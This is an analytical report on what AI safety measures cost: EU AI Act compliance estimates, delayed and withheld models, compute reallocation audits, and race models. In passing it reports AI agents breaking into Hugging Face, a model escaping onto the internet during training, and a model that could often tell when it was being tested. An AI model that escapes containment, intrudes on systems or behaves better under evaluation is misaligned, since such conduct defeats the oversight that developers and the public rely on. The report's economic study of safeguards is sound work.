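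CEPS was right that the €31 billion figure greatly overstated the study's result. But its reply included only the cost of meeting the requirements, and by the study's estimate, outside assessments would add nearly as much. Neither total includes the cost of setting up quality management systems.

The 17% figure alone isn't enough to support the claim about investment. If every system cost 17% more, a company with a fixed budget could buy about 15% less AI. If only a tenth of systems cost more, the reduction would be about 1.5%. Investment could fall further if companies cancelled projects, but a cost estimate can't show how many would.

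CEPS's criticism was weaker on small companies. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost for a small or mid-sized company that deploys a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS called this too high and suggested that he had added the one-off and yearly costs together. The study adds them too, and its upper estimate is €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. Mueller's mistake was to apply the figure too widely. According to the technology news site Tech Monitor, he defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For 50 employees, the study's upper estimate is €319,000. A company that only uses a system bought from someone else wouldn't need a quality management system, because the draft required one only from providers.

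### Work that companies would do anyway

The two sides also disagreed about whether to count a quality management system among the law's costs. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading". ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller defended including it. This disagreement concerns the €400,000 figure, since the €31 billion figure can be calculated without quality management costs.

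The Commission similarly told Tech Monitor that companies had to make their products robust and accurate anyway to sell them. Mueller answered that, if so, the law was less necessary. The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

Mueller's point is a good one, because a company that already tests its system properly gains little from a duty to test it. The law adds cost and protection mainly at companies that don't already test properly. An estimate that assumes most companies already comply should therefore also assume a smaller benefit. The law still has some benefit at careful companies, because customers and regulators can check documents that those companies might otherwise have kept private or never written.

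Nobody had measured how much of the required work companies already did. Renda and colleagues assumed that industries that use a lot of data were better prepared, and that preparation could save at most half the cost. On that basis, IT companies would save 50% at first and transport companies less than 6%. The average saving would reach 36% by 2025, which would lower the cost for the reference system from €29,277 to €18,629.

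The Commission used the study but left out some of its costs. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, say the Center for Data Innovation missed this difference. The Commission treated robustness and accuracy as normal business expenses and assigned human oversight to the system's user, which left €10,780 for the supplier. After a further reduction for work already under way, it expected €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4% of the development cost. Assigning oversight to the user lowers the supplier's costs but doesn't remove the expense of employing a data scientist to do it.

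### From forecasts to actual spending

All of these figures are forecasts from before the law applied to anyone. Later estimates are not necessarily better. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is more than double Renda and colleagues' forecast of €1.5 billion for 2025, which included outside assessments. DIGITALEUROPE's members also reported that their overall compliance costs had risen by 13% in six years. The 13% figure is closer to an observed cost, but it covers every kind of regulation and was reported by companies that want less regulation.

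Reported spending on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has varied widely between surveys. Renda and colleagues collected several surveys of small and mid-sized companies. In one, 18% had spent more than €50,000. In another, by a company that sells privacy software, 74% had spent more than $100,000. A survey of companies in Dublin found that nine in ten smaller ones had spent €5,000. The surveys covered different companies and probably counted different things, so an early survey of spending on the AI Act could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

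American estimates have similar problems. Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, says that amendments to California's privacy law are a useful benchmark and that AI rules could cost billions of dollars. He calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and tries using language models to produce them instead.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that a third of small business owners would scale down their use of AI if they had to follow rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth would be less likely to use it. The owners were answering a hypothetical question, and those who expect a law to be expensive may change their minds once they know what compliance actually costs.

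### What society gets for the money

Compliance costs are only part of a law's effect on society, so a figure such as €700 million a year is not enough to judge whether the law is worthwhile. The CEPS study left out the harm that the rules might prevent and indirect costs such as delayed sales.

The Robodebt scheme lost the Australian government at least A$1.1 billion, or roughly €650 million, which is close to the higher CEPS forecast of €726 million for meeting the high-risk requirements across the EU in 2025. Preventing one failure of that size each year would nearly cover the cost of compliance, even without counting the harm to the people who received false debts. But Robodebt's managers ignored warnings that the scheme was unlawful, and they might have ignored a risk assessment too.

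Rules can also reduce some costs. The Commission argued that people would buy more AI products if they trusted them, and that clear rules would make it easier for suppliers to develop new ones. If each extra customer added €10,000 in profit, three would cover the €29,277 for the reference system. Nobody has shown that the law attracts those customers. The effect is most plausible for products such as medical software, whose quality buyers can't easily judge.

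The argument about duplicated checks is stronger because the saving is easier to calculate. A company selling one system in ten countries would pay €230,000 if each country required its own €23,000 assessment, but €23,000 if all ten accepted the same one. Businesses often make this argument. In the survey Crenshaw reports, 65% of small businesses were worried about legal and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI rules.

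A shared law saves money only if it replaces other rules. The Parliament Magazine criticizes some EU laws for repeating or contradicting one another, and a company that has to write the same report in two formats gains nothing from the second. In the CEPS study, combining an AI assessment with an existing product assessment saves €6,200 per system without removing any requirements.

### Building systems that follow the law

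Most of these duties apply to companies, and a company can complete all its paperwork even if its AI agent lies to customers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems that follow the law themselves. Such an agent wouldn't make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, and would respect copyright when building a website. Kolt and colleagues see this as an addition to regulating companies, and regard obeying the law as a minimum standard for an AI system's behaviour.

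They don't estimate the cost, but the work they describe would be expensive. Developers have to decide which country's law applies when the user, the server and the people affected are in different places. They also have to choose which areas of law to cover and how certain they need to be that the system will comply, and then test whether it does. One proposed method gives the system a legal database for each jurisdiction to check before it acts, and somebody has to keep those databases up to date.

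Suppose the hypothetical service with a million requests a day searches such a database for 10% of them, and each search costs half as much as an ordinary answer. The searches would cost $500 a day, or $182,500 a year. If the service covered 50 jurisdictions and paid a lawyer $800 a month to update each jurisdiction's database, the updates would cost $480,000 a year.

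## Delayed training, withheld models and lost sales

The CEPS study of the EU's AI Act left out the sales a company loses while it makes a product safe enough to release. Lost sales are one cost of delay, along with idle computing and slower research. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training and withheld finished models for safety reasons, but they have published few audited figures on the cost.

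### Postponed and lost income

Suppose a company releases a model *D* days late. Some customers wait and buy it when it arrives. The company still gets their money, so it loses only what the money would have earned in the meantime. Other customers go to a rival and stay there. The total is:

delay cost = *P* × *i* × *D* / 365 + *L* + *C* + *R*

Here *P* is the postponed income, after subtracting the expense of serving customers, and *i* is the yearly return the company could have earned on it. *L* is the income lost for good, *C* is the cost of computing and staff that the company pays for but can't use, and *R* is the cost of slower later research.

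A hypothetical company expects $1 billion in sales from a new model and releases it six weeks late. Customers who would spend $800 million wait, but customers who would spend $200 million sign with a rival. At a yearly return of 10%, postponing the $800 million costs $9.2 million, so the lost sales cost more than 20 times as much as the postponed ones. If the company also rents computing for $5 million a day and 30% of it sits idle during the delay, that adds $63 million, for a total of about $272 million before counting any effect on research.

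A delayed release can also reduce income without any customer leaving. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model normally sells for 26 weeks and its replacement still arrives on the original date, a six-week delay cuts its time on sale by 23%. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each struggled to stay ahead of the others for long, so a company that loses customers to a better model may win some back with its next one.

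### OpenAI's pauses

In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had slowed model training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, which gave it time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

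A short pause in training can cost less than the safeguards it makes time for. Suppose a company spends $10 million a day on computing for reinforcement learning. Leaving it all idle for two weeks wastes $140 million. Monitoring that adds 20%, as OpenAI estimated for its own system, costs $2 million a day and exceeds $140 million after 70 days. If the company finds other work for half of the idle chips, monitoring costs more than the pause after 35 days. Lost sales could still make the pause more expensive, since it is more likely than monitoring to delay a release.

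In September, after one of its models escaped onto the internet during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. An open-ended pause is harder to plan around than one of known length, because a company can't promise its idle chips to another team for two weeks if training might resume tomorrow.

### Finished models that stay unreleased

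At the end of September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By then a developer has already paid for most of the training. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and could keep selling it, so it lost only the difference between what the two models would earn. To use invented figures, if the new model would have earned $30 million a day and the old one earns $25 million, each day of delay costs $5 million.

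Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to about 40 organisations, which could use it only for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic wanted to give them time to secure critical software before attackers had similar tools. But an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

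Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Such a lead ends when rivals catch up, even if the model is still unreleased, so the income from it is lost rather than postponed. If a company is five months ahead and the lead brings in an extra $100 million a month, holding the model back for four months loses $400 million.

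A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. So withholding a model needn't slow the developer's research, but delaying the model's training does.

### Anthropic's November delay

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause. But by the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

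In a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

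He called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a 12-month one.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about $184 million a day. If the next model would have raised that by 10%, which is a guess, a six-week delay would mean roughly $774 million in lost sales. The true loss could be smaller, because some of those sales are only postponed and Anthropic saves the cost of serving them. Some of the safety work might also have delayed the release later if Anthropic had not done it first. But revenue had grown 47% in a single quarter, so six weeks of sales could be worth much more by the time the model is ready.

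The cost of idle computing depends on what else Anthropic can do with the chips. By the end of September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists cloud contracts worth $252 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". But Anthropic told investors that it might not secure enough computing to serve its customers, so it can probably use many of the chips that pretraining leaves free.

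### Moving staff and waiting to use new models

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people are about 2% of its 5,300 staff. Anthropic would have paid their salaries anyway, but it loses the work they would otherwise have done. That loss may be large if they were among the people who knew most about training models.

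Some of the new work also protects the company's own property. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters that make its models and technical secrets harder to steal, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company with no ethical concerns might pay for much of this, so only part of the delay results from ethical constraints.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days.

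The cost depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it makes researchers *k* times as fast, waiting *W* days sets the next model back by:

setback = *W* × (1 − 1 / *k*)

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A developer therefore loses the most by waiting when a new model would speed up research the most, which is also when outsiders would most want time to examine it. If the model made research 1.2 times as fast, Anthropic would lose much less from the 14-day wait than from the six-week delay.

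These steps go further than thezvi had expected. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, he concluded that the company would invite outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted that the company's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

A developer can lose a customer over a value constraint even when the constraint delays nothing. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to remove limits on how the US Defense Department could use its models, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it "may experience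 material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result. The warning doesn't establish how much Anthropic lost.

Anthropic warned that the dispute put its relationships with commercial customers at risk, as well as its government contracts. Two customers, neither with a long-term contract, supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. If the dispute drove one of them away, Anthropic could lose over $500 million a year at 2025 sales levels.

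Anthropic also lost sales in June, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions. Because the government had imposed them, the lost sales aren't part of the cost of the limits Anthropic chose for itself.

### Moving computing away from capability research

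Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by limiting how much computing companies use to make models more capable. In their illustration, a company with no limit uses 66% of its computing for capability research. Under the limit, it uses 20% for capability research and 51% to serve customers, leaving 29% for safeguards, other research and idle machines, up from about 15%.

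The company could earn more at first, since its chips would be serving customers instead of running experiments. Suppose it pays $10 million a day for computing and moves 30% of it to customers, who pay $1.50 for every dollar of computing they use. Sales rise by $4.5 million a day while the computing bill stays the same. The cost comes later, when its models improve more slowly, or sooner if too few customers want the extra capacity at that price.

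Checking that a company has moved its computing takes a lot of record-keeping. Dean and Larsen want every job logged with its owner, chip type and hours used. The log would also include the code and data for research jobs, and identify the model for jobs that run one. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.

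The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of that computing were really capability research, a sample of 30 would miss it 4% of the time (0.9^30), assuming the descriptions were honest and readers could recognise the work. If the share were 1%, the sample would miss it 74% of the time.

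Dean and Larsen think their basic method can't verify a slowdown because it is too easy to cheat. They estimate that with stronger auditing, the error would be about 6%. If this means six percentage points of all computing, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%, almost a third more than it reported. They also want companies to put the reports in documents where false statements bring penalties, such as financial disclosures.

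Similar records could help verify a waiting period. They would show which model each internal job used and whether that job started any AI research, so an auditor could look for capability research that used a new model within its first 14 days.

### What rivals do during a delay

How much income a delayed company permanently loses depends on whether its rivals keep advancing. ChinaTalk considers how a slowdown by American developers would affect Chinese ones. It cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and argues that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. They can follow it through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They can also wait for methods and training data to become cheaper.

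If American companies hold back new models, Chinese companies have less to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to leave the American lead about the same, or even widen it. If American models arrived six weeks late and this slowed Chinese developers by three weeks, the lead would shrink by three weeks instead of six.

Limits on computing would shorten the lead more. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that American companies have about 16 times as much computing as Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Cutting capability research from 66% of computing to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, removes 1.7 doublings and would shorten the lead by between five and six months. This calculation is rough because it assumes that research computing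 affects the lead in the same way as total computing and ignores how much Chinese developers would slow down too. It fits ChinaTalk's view that such limits would use up a good part of the lead but not all of it.

The argument is weaker for a company that slows down alone. When Anthropic delays a model, Chinese developers can still learn from OpenAI's, and Anthropic's customers can switch to OpenAI. Better protection against distillation would also weaken the argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If Chinese developers no longer learn much from American models, delaying those models won't slow them much.

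ChinaTalk adds that the revenue American companies lose wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. But Chinese models' low prices make switching to them tempting. Yeni Şafak reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Commercial motives

Critics doubt that these delays cost the companies as much as the companies imply. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic disclosed the delay as a business risk in its October prospectus, and presented it as safety leadership only after selling its shares. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

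Calling for a slowdown can also help a company commercially. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because cheaper Chinese models are undercutting American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both still think the companies' safety concerns are genuine. A company that has just raised $81 billion from investors can bear the fixed costs of testing and waiting more easily than a small competitor can, much as a quality management system costs a small firm more per employee.

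A commercial benefit offsets part of what a delay costs the company. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes do the same. He also says, in passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

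Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors saw much cost in the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading.

OpenAI's postponed stock-market listing is just as hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times linked it to growing safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI first wanted to see how investors received Anthropic's shares. If both reasons mattered, safety accounts for only part of what OpenAI loses by waiting.

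## How assumptions about cost change deployment choices

Companies seldom know all of these costs when they decide whether to adopt a safeguard, so they act on a guess. A company that counted everyone's interests would adopt a value constraint whenever the harm it could expect to prevent was greater than the constraint's full cost. Let *p* be the chance of an incident on a given day without the constraint, *H* the harm an incident does, and *e* the share of incidents that the constraint prevents. The condition is:

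*p* × *H* × *e* > full cost per day

The full cost includes computing, staff time, lost performance, refused requests and delay.

The hypothetical service with a million requests a day could run a monitor with a 20% overhead for $2,000 a day and have people review one request in a thousand for $3,333 a day in wages. The total would be $5,333 a day, or about $1.9 million a year. If these checks also block 500 harmless requests a day, each worth $0.10 to users, the daily total rises to $5,383.

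Suppose an incident does $10 million of harm and the two safeguards prevent half of all incidents. The safeguards are worth their cost if the service would have an incident more often than once every 930 days without them. If it would have one only every ten years, the safeguards cost about four times as much as the harm they prevent.

The service should also test each safeguard separately. If it would have an incident every 500 days without safeguards, the expected harm is $20,000 a day. The monitor alone prevents 40% of that, or $8,000, and costs $2,000. Adding human review raises the share to 50%, which prevents another $2,000 of harm but costs another $3,333. The package passes the test, but the service would do better with the monitor alone or with much less review.

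The harm a constraint prevents is usually harder to estimate than its cost. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell that researchers were testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so a developer that relies on test results may underestimate *p*.

### Assuming that a safeguard is free

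A manager who thinks that a safeguard is free sees no need for a budget or for rules that make people use it.

Suppose the service promises to review 1,000 cases a day but gives the job to three existing employees instead of hiring reviewers. Even if they do nothing else for eight hours, they have 86 seconds per case instead of five minutes. At $40 an hour, the service also loses $960 worth of their other work each day, a loss that appears in no safety budget. Similarly, at the software company, the average reviewer's load doubled and the share of changes with a written comment fell by almost half. Robodebt's planners likewise counted the saving from removing human checks but not the cost of the mistakes those checks would have caught.

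An unfunded safeguard is also easy to drop. When the service has to hire reviewers, it faces an unplanned $1.2 million a year in wages, perhaps after a long period without incidents. If it cancels the review without telling customers, they may keep relying on a check that no longer exists.

### Assuming that a safeguard is unaffordable

A company that expects a safeguard to be ruinously expensive has little reason to measure its cost, so it may never discover its mistake. Suppose a classifier would prevent $500 of harm a day on the hypothetical service. The service was right to reject the 2025 design of Anthropic's classifiers, which would have cost $2,370 a day, but the 2026 design would cost about $100 a day. A manager who still relies on the old figure gives up a net benefit of about $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. A $20,000 trial of the 2026 design would pay for itself in about 50 days.

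Rodolfa and colleagues expected fairness to reduce accuracy. An agency that shared this expectation and never tested it would have kept a large gap between groups to avoid a loss of at most one percentage point of precision.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that AI companies make decisions based on the costs and gains they know about, so better information can change what they adopt. The essay defines an alignment tax as an investment in alignment that a company expects to hurt its profits over the next three to 12 months. A safeguard that costs $100,000 now and brings in $300,000 of business after 18 months therefore counts as a tax, even though the company eventually gains from it.

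### When other people bear the harm

A company may estimate every cost correctly and still reject a safeguard that society would want. If the company bears only a share *k* of the harm, its own condition is:

*k* × *p* × *H* × *e* > the company's cost

The two safeguards cost the hypothetical service $5,333 a day and prevent $10,000 of expected harm. If the service would have to pay for only 30% of that harm, the safeguards save it $3,000 a day, which is less than they cost. Society would still gain $4,667 a day, less the small cost of refused requests. A law that made the service pay for at least 54% of the harm would make the safeguards profitable.

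Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm pays at most a tenth of it. Under a proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), all frontier AI companies would share the damages that the responsible company couldn't pay, much as US insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer. A longer version in Lawfare adds that companies would then have a reason to monitor one another. The responsible company would still lose no more than it owns, so the plan depends on rivals being able to see a danger and act on it.

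A company can also constrain its system too much when other people bear some of the resulting harm. For example, users bear most of the loss from false refusals, while the company bears the embarrassment when its chatbot says something offensive, so the company can refuse more requests than would be best for everyone.

Outside pressure doesn't always correct the company's choice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) first considers a developer that cares about safety but has to hurry because of a rival. That developer picks the safeguards that remove the most risk for their cost, so making a safeguard cheaper makes its systems safer. A developer that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff may choose differently. If $1,000 a day could buy either a monitor that prevents $4,000 of harm or a report that prevents $500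 but pleases a regulator, this developer may buy the report. People who want more safety then have to ask for particular measures that outsiders can understand and check.

### How much a competitive market allows

Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance cost might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who buy access to a model through an API can easily switch suppliers, so a company that charges 10% more could lose many of them in the long run.

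Leike gave the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. As Leike acknowledged, this is weak evidence because the products differed in several other ways. People might have preferred the competitors for their price, style or availability even if all three had the same restrictions.

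Estimates of how customers respond to prices are more direct evidence. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues that puts the short-run price elasticity of demand for language model tokens just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% price rise reduces the tokens sold by about 10% and revenue by about 1%, which a company could survive. But customers have more time to switch in the long run, and they leave faster when only one supplier raises its price.

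OpenAI accepted a 20% overhead for monitoring in internal research, so 10% isn't a general limit. But Leike's claim is about products that customers can compare.

Investors also put pressure on AI developers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Developers need to profit from that investment, which gives them a reason to stay ahead of competitors even if they would prefer to slow down.

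### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this pressure into a mathematical model in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each developer has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows development, so a developer's score is:

score = *c* − *s*

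The developer with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every developer with nothing, whoever caused it.

Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and both regard losing as no better than disaster. The weaker one can reach a score of 0.5 by abandoning safety. The stronger one can match that only if its safety is no higher than 0.2, so it wins with an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival's capability were 0.1, the stronger one could keep its safety at 0.6. A larger lead makes the winner safer because it doesn't have to give up as much safety to win.

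Overestimating a rival can have the same effect as a smaller lead. If the leader thinks the rival's capability is 0.6 when it is really 0.5, the leader cuts its safety from 0.2 to 0.1. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work concluding that a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and increase the risk. But a developer that learns it is far behind may give up, which reduces the risk.

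*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a very large disaster need not make developers wait, because the disaster would hit all the competitors. Suppose there are two developers, and either one's system would have a 10% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage to each of them. If the first developer waits, its rival will release. The first developer therefore faces an expected loss of $1 trillion either way. By releasing first, it also gets a 90% chance of a $100 billion prize, worth $90 billion. If the disaster were ten times as large, the expected loss would rise equally in both cases, and releasing first would still be worth $90 billion more.

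The conclusion in this example depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't reduce the danger. If waiting lowered the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, it would save $200 billion in expected losses, more than the $90 billion gained by releasing first. A developer will race if it thinks its restraint makes no difference, but may wait if it thinks rivals will use the time to make their systems safer.

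### When cheaper safety reduces risk

In the race above, the leader can be safer if safety lowers its score less. Let *t* be the score lost per unit of safety, so that the score is *c* − *t* × *s*. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.2 / *t* before its score falls below the rival's capability of 0.5. Halving *t* from 1 to 0.5 doubles this safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. When *t* is 0.2, the leader can be fully safe, because full safety lowers its score by no more than its lead.

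But that model fixes each developer's capability. In practice, a developer can use what it saves on safety to build a more powerful system. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled this choice. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a failure their model can illustrate, in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI safer and share it with everyone, yet the systems that companies deploy several years later are just as risky as before. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) applies a similar approach to two competing states. It examines how their relative knowledge, mutual hostility and the severity of the trade-off affect their willingness to cut corners.

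Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give equations that make the choice easier to follow. A developer divides its computing between safety, *X*ₛ, and performance, *X*ₚ. Its performance *P* and its odds of avoiding disaster *S* are:

*P* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*S* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *P*^−*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of research is, and *α* and *β* measure how much extra computing helps. *θ* is the severity of the trade-off, meaning how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

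Suppose a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, of avoiding disaster, and then a breakthrough doubles *A*. If the developer changes nothing else, the odds double to 18 to 1. If it also raises performance by 50%, those odds are divided by 1.5^*θ*. The table gives the developer's chance of avoiding disaster if it spends the same amount of computing on safety throughout.

| Performance after the breakthrough | Mild trade-off (*θ* = 1) | Severe trade-off (*θ* = 2) |
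|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 50% higher | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| Twice as high | 90.0% | 81.8% |

When the trade-off between safety and performance is mild, the developer cancels the whole safety gain by doubling performance. When it is severe, a 50% increase in performance is enough to make the system more dangerous than it was before the breakthrough.

How far developers go depends on the competition. Jensen and colleagues assume that each one's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and that a disaster costs everyone. Take two identical developers with *α* and *β* at 0.5 and *θ* at 1, and let a disaster cost each of them as much as winning is worth. If each starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that both avoid it is 81%. When *A* doubles, solving the equations gives these changes:

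- Each developer spends 23% less computing on safety and 51% more on performance.
- The chance that both avoid disaster rises to 86%.
- If they had not changed their spending, it would have risen to 90%.

Competition therefore offsets a little under half of the gain in this case. Cheaper safety still reduces risk, but a forecast that leaves out developers' responses would overstate the benefit.

Cheaper computing helps both safety and performance research. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that it increases the risk of disaster if *θ* is greater than *α* / *β*. With *α* and *β* at 0.5 and *θ* at 2, quadrupling the computing for both kinds of research halves the odds of avoiding disaster. With *θ* at 0.5, the same change raises those odds by 41%.

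In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. But a subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitors often increases the risk. These results depend on values that nobody knows well. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied the effect of more computing on safety much less than its effect on performance.

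### Taking computing from customers or from research

A regulator that requires more safety research must also consider where the computing will come from. Gan compares two sources, customers and capability research, in a model of one regulated developer. The developer starts by using 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to develop AI that surpasses top experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of the AI in the process. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements.

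The regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months. That value grows with the square root of their computing, so it falls by a smaller percentage than the computing does. If all the extra computing for safety research comes from customers at a constant rate, their share falls from 45% to 35.2%, which preserves 88.5% of the value (√(35.2/45)), and the share for safety research rises from 5% to 14.8%.

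Taking a percentage point of computing from capability research rather than from customers reduces the danger about 25% more, since safety researchers get more time before each advance. But it also delays the finished AI, so customers wait longer for the computing that capability research will then no longer need. Counting that delay, customers lose 68% more from a point taken from research than from a point taken from them directly, so it is better to take the computing from customers. If they couldn't use the freed computing, they would lose 6% less from a point taken from research, and research should contribute as well.

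In the simulations, customer-funded safety has these effects on the chance of catastrophe:

| Policy | Starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no extra safety research | 75% | 25% |
| Extra safety research, mostly early | 51% | 14% |

These figures are model outputs, not forecasts. If safety research proceeds at a constant rate, the same loss of services lowers the 75% only to 58%. Early safety research does more because it reduces all later danger, and because customers lose less when there is less computing and AI models are weaker.

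The best source of computing depends on how computing is divided at the start. If capability research uses more than 64% of it, then in the model it is better to take computing from research, regardless of what customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. The best source also changes if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of the value of their services, because each further cut hurts them more.

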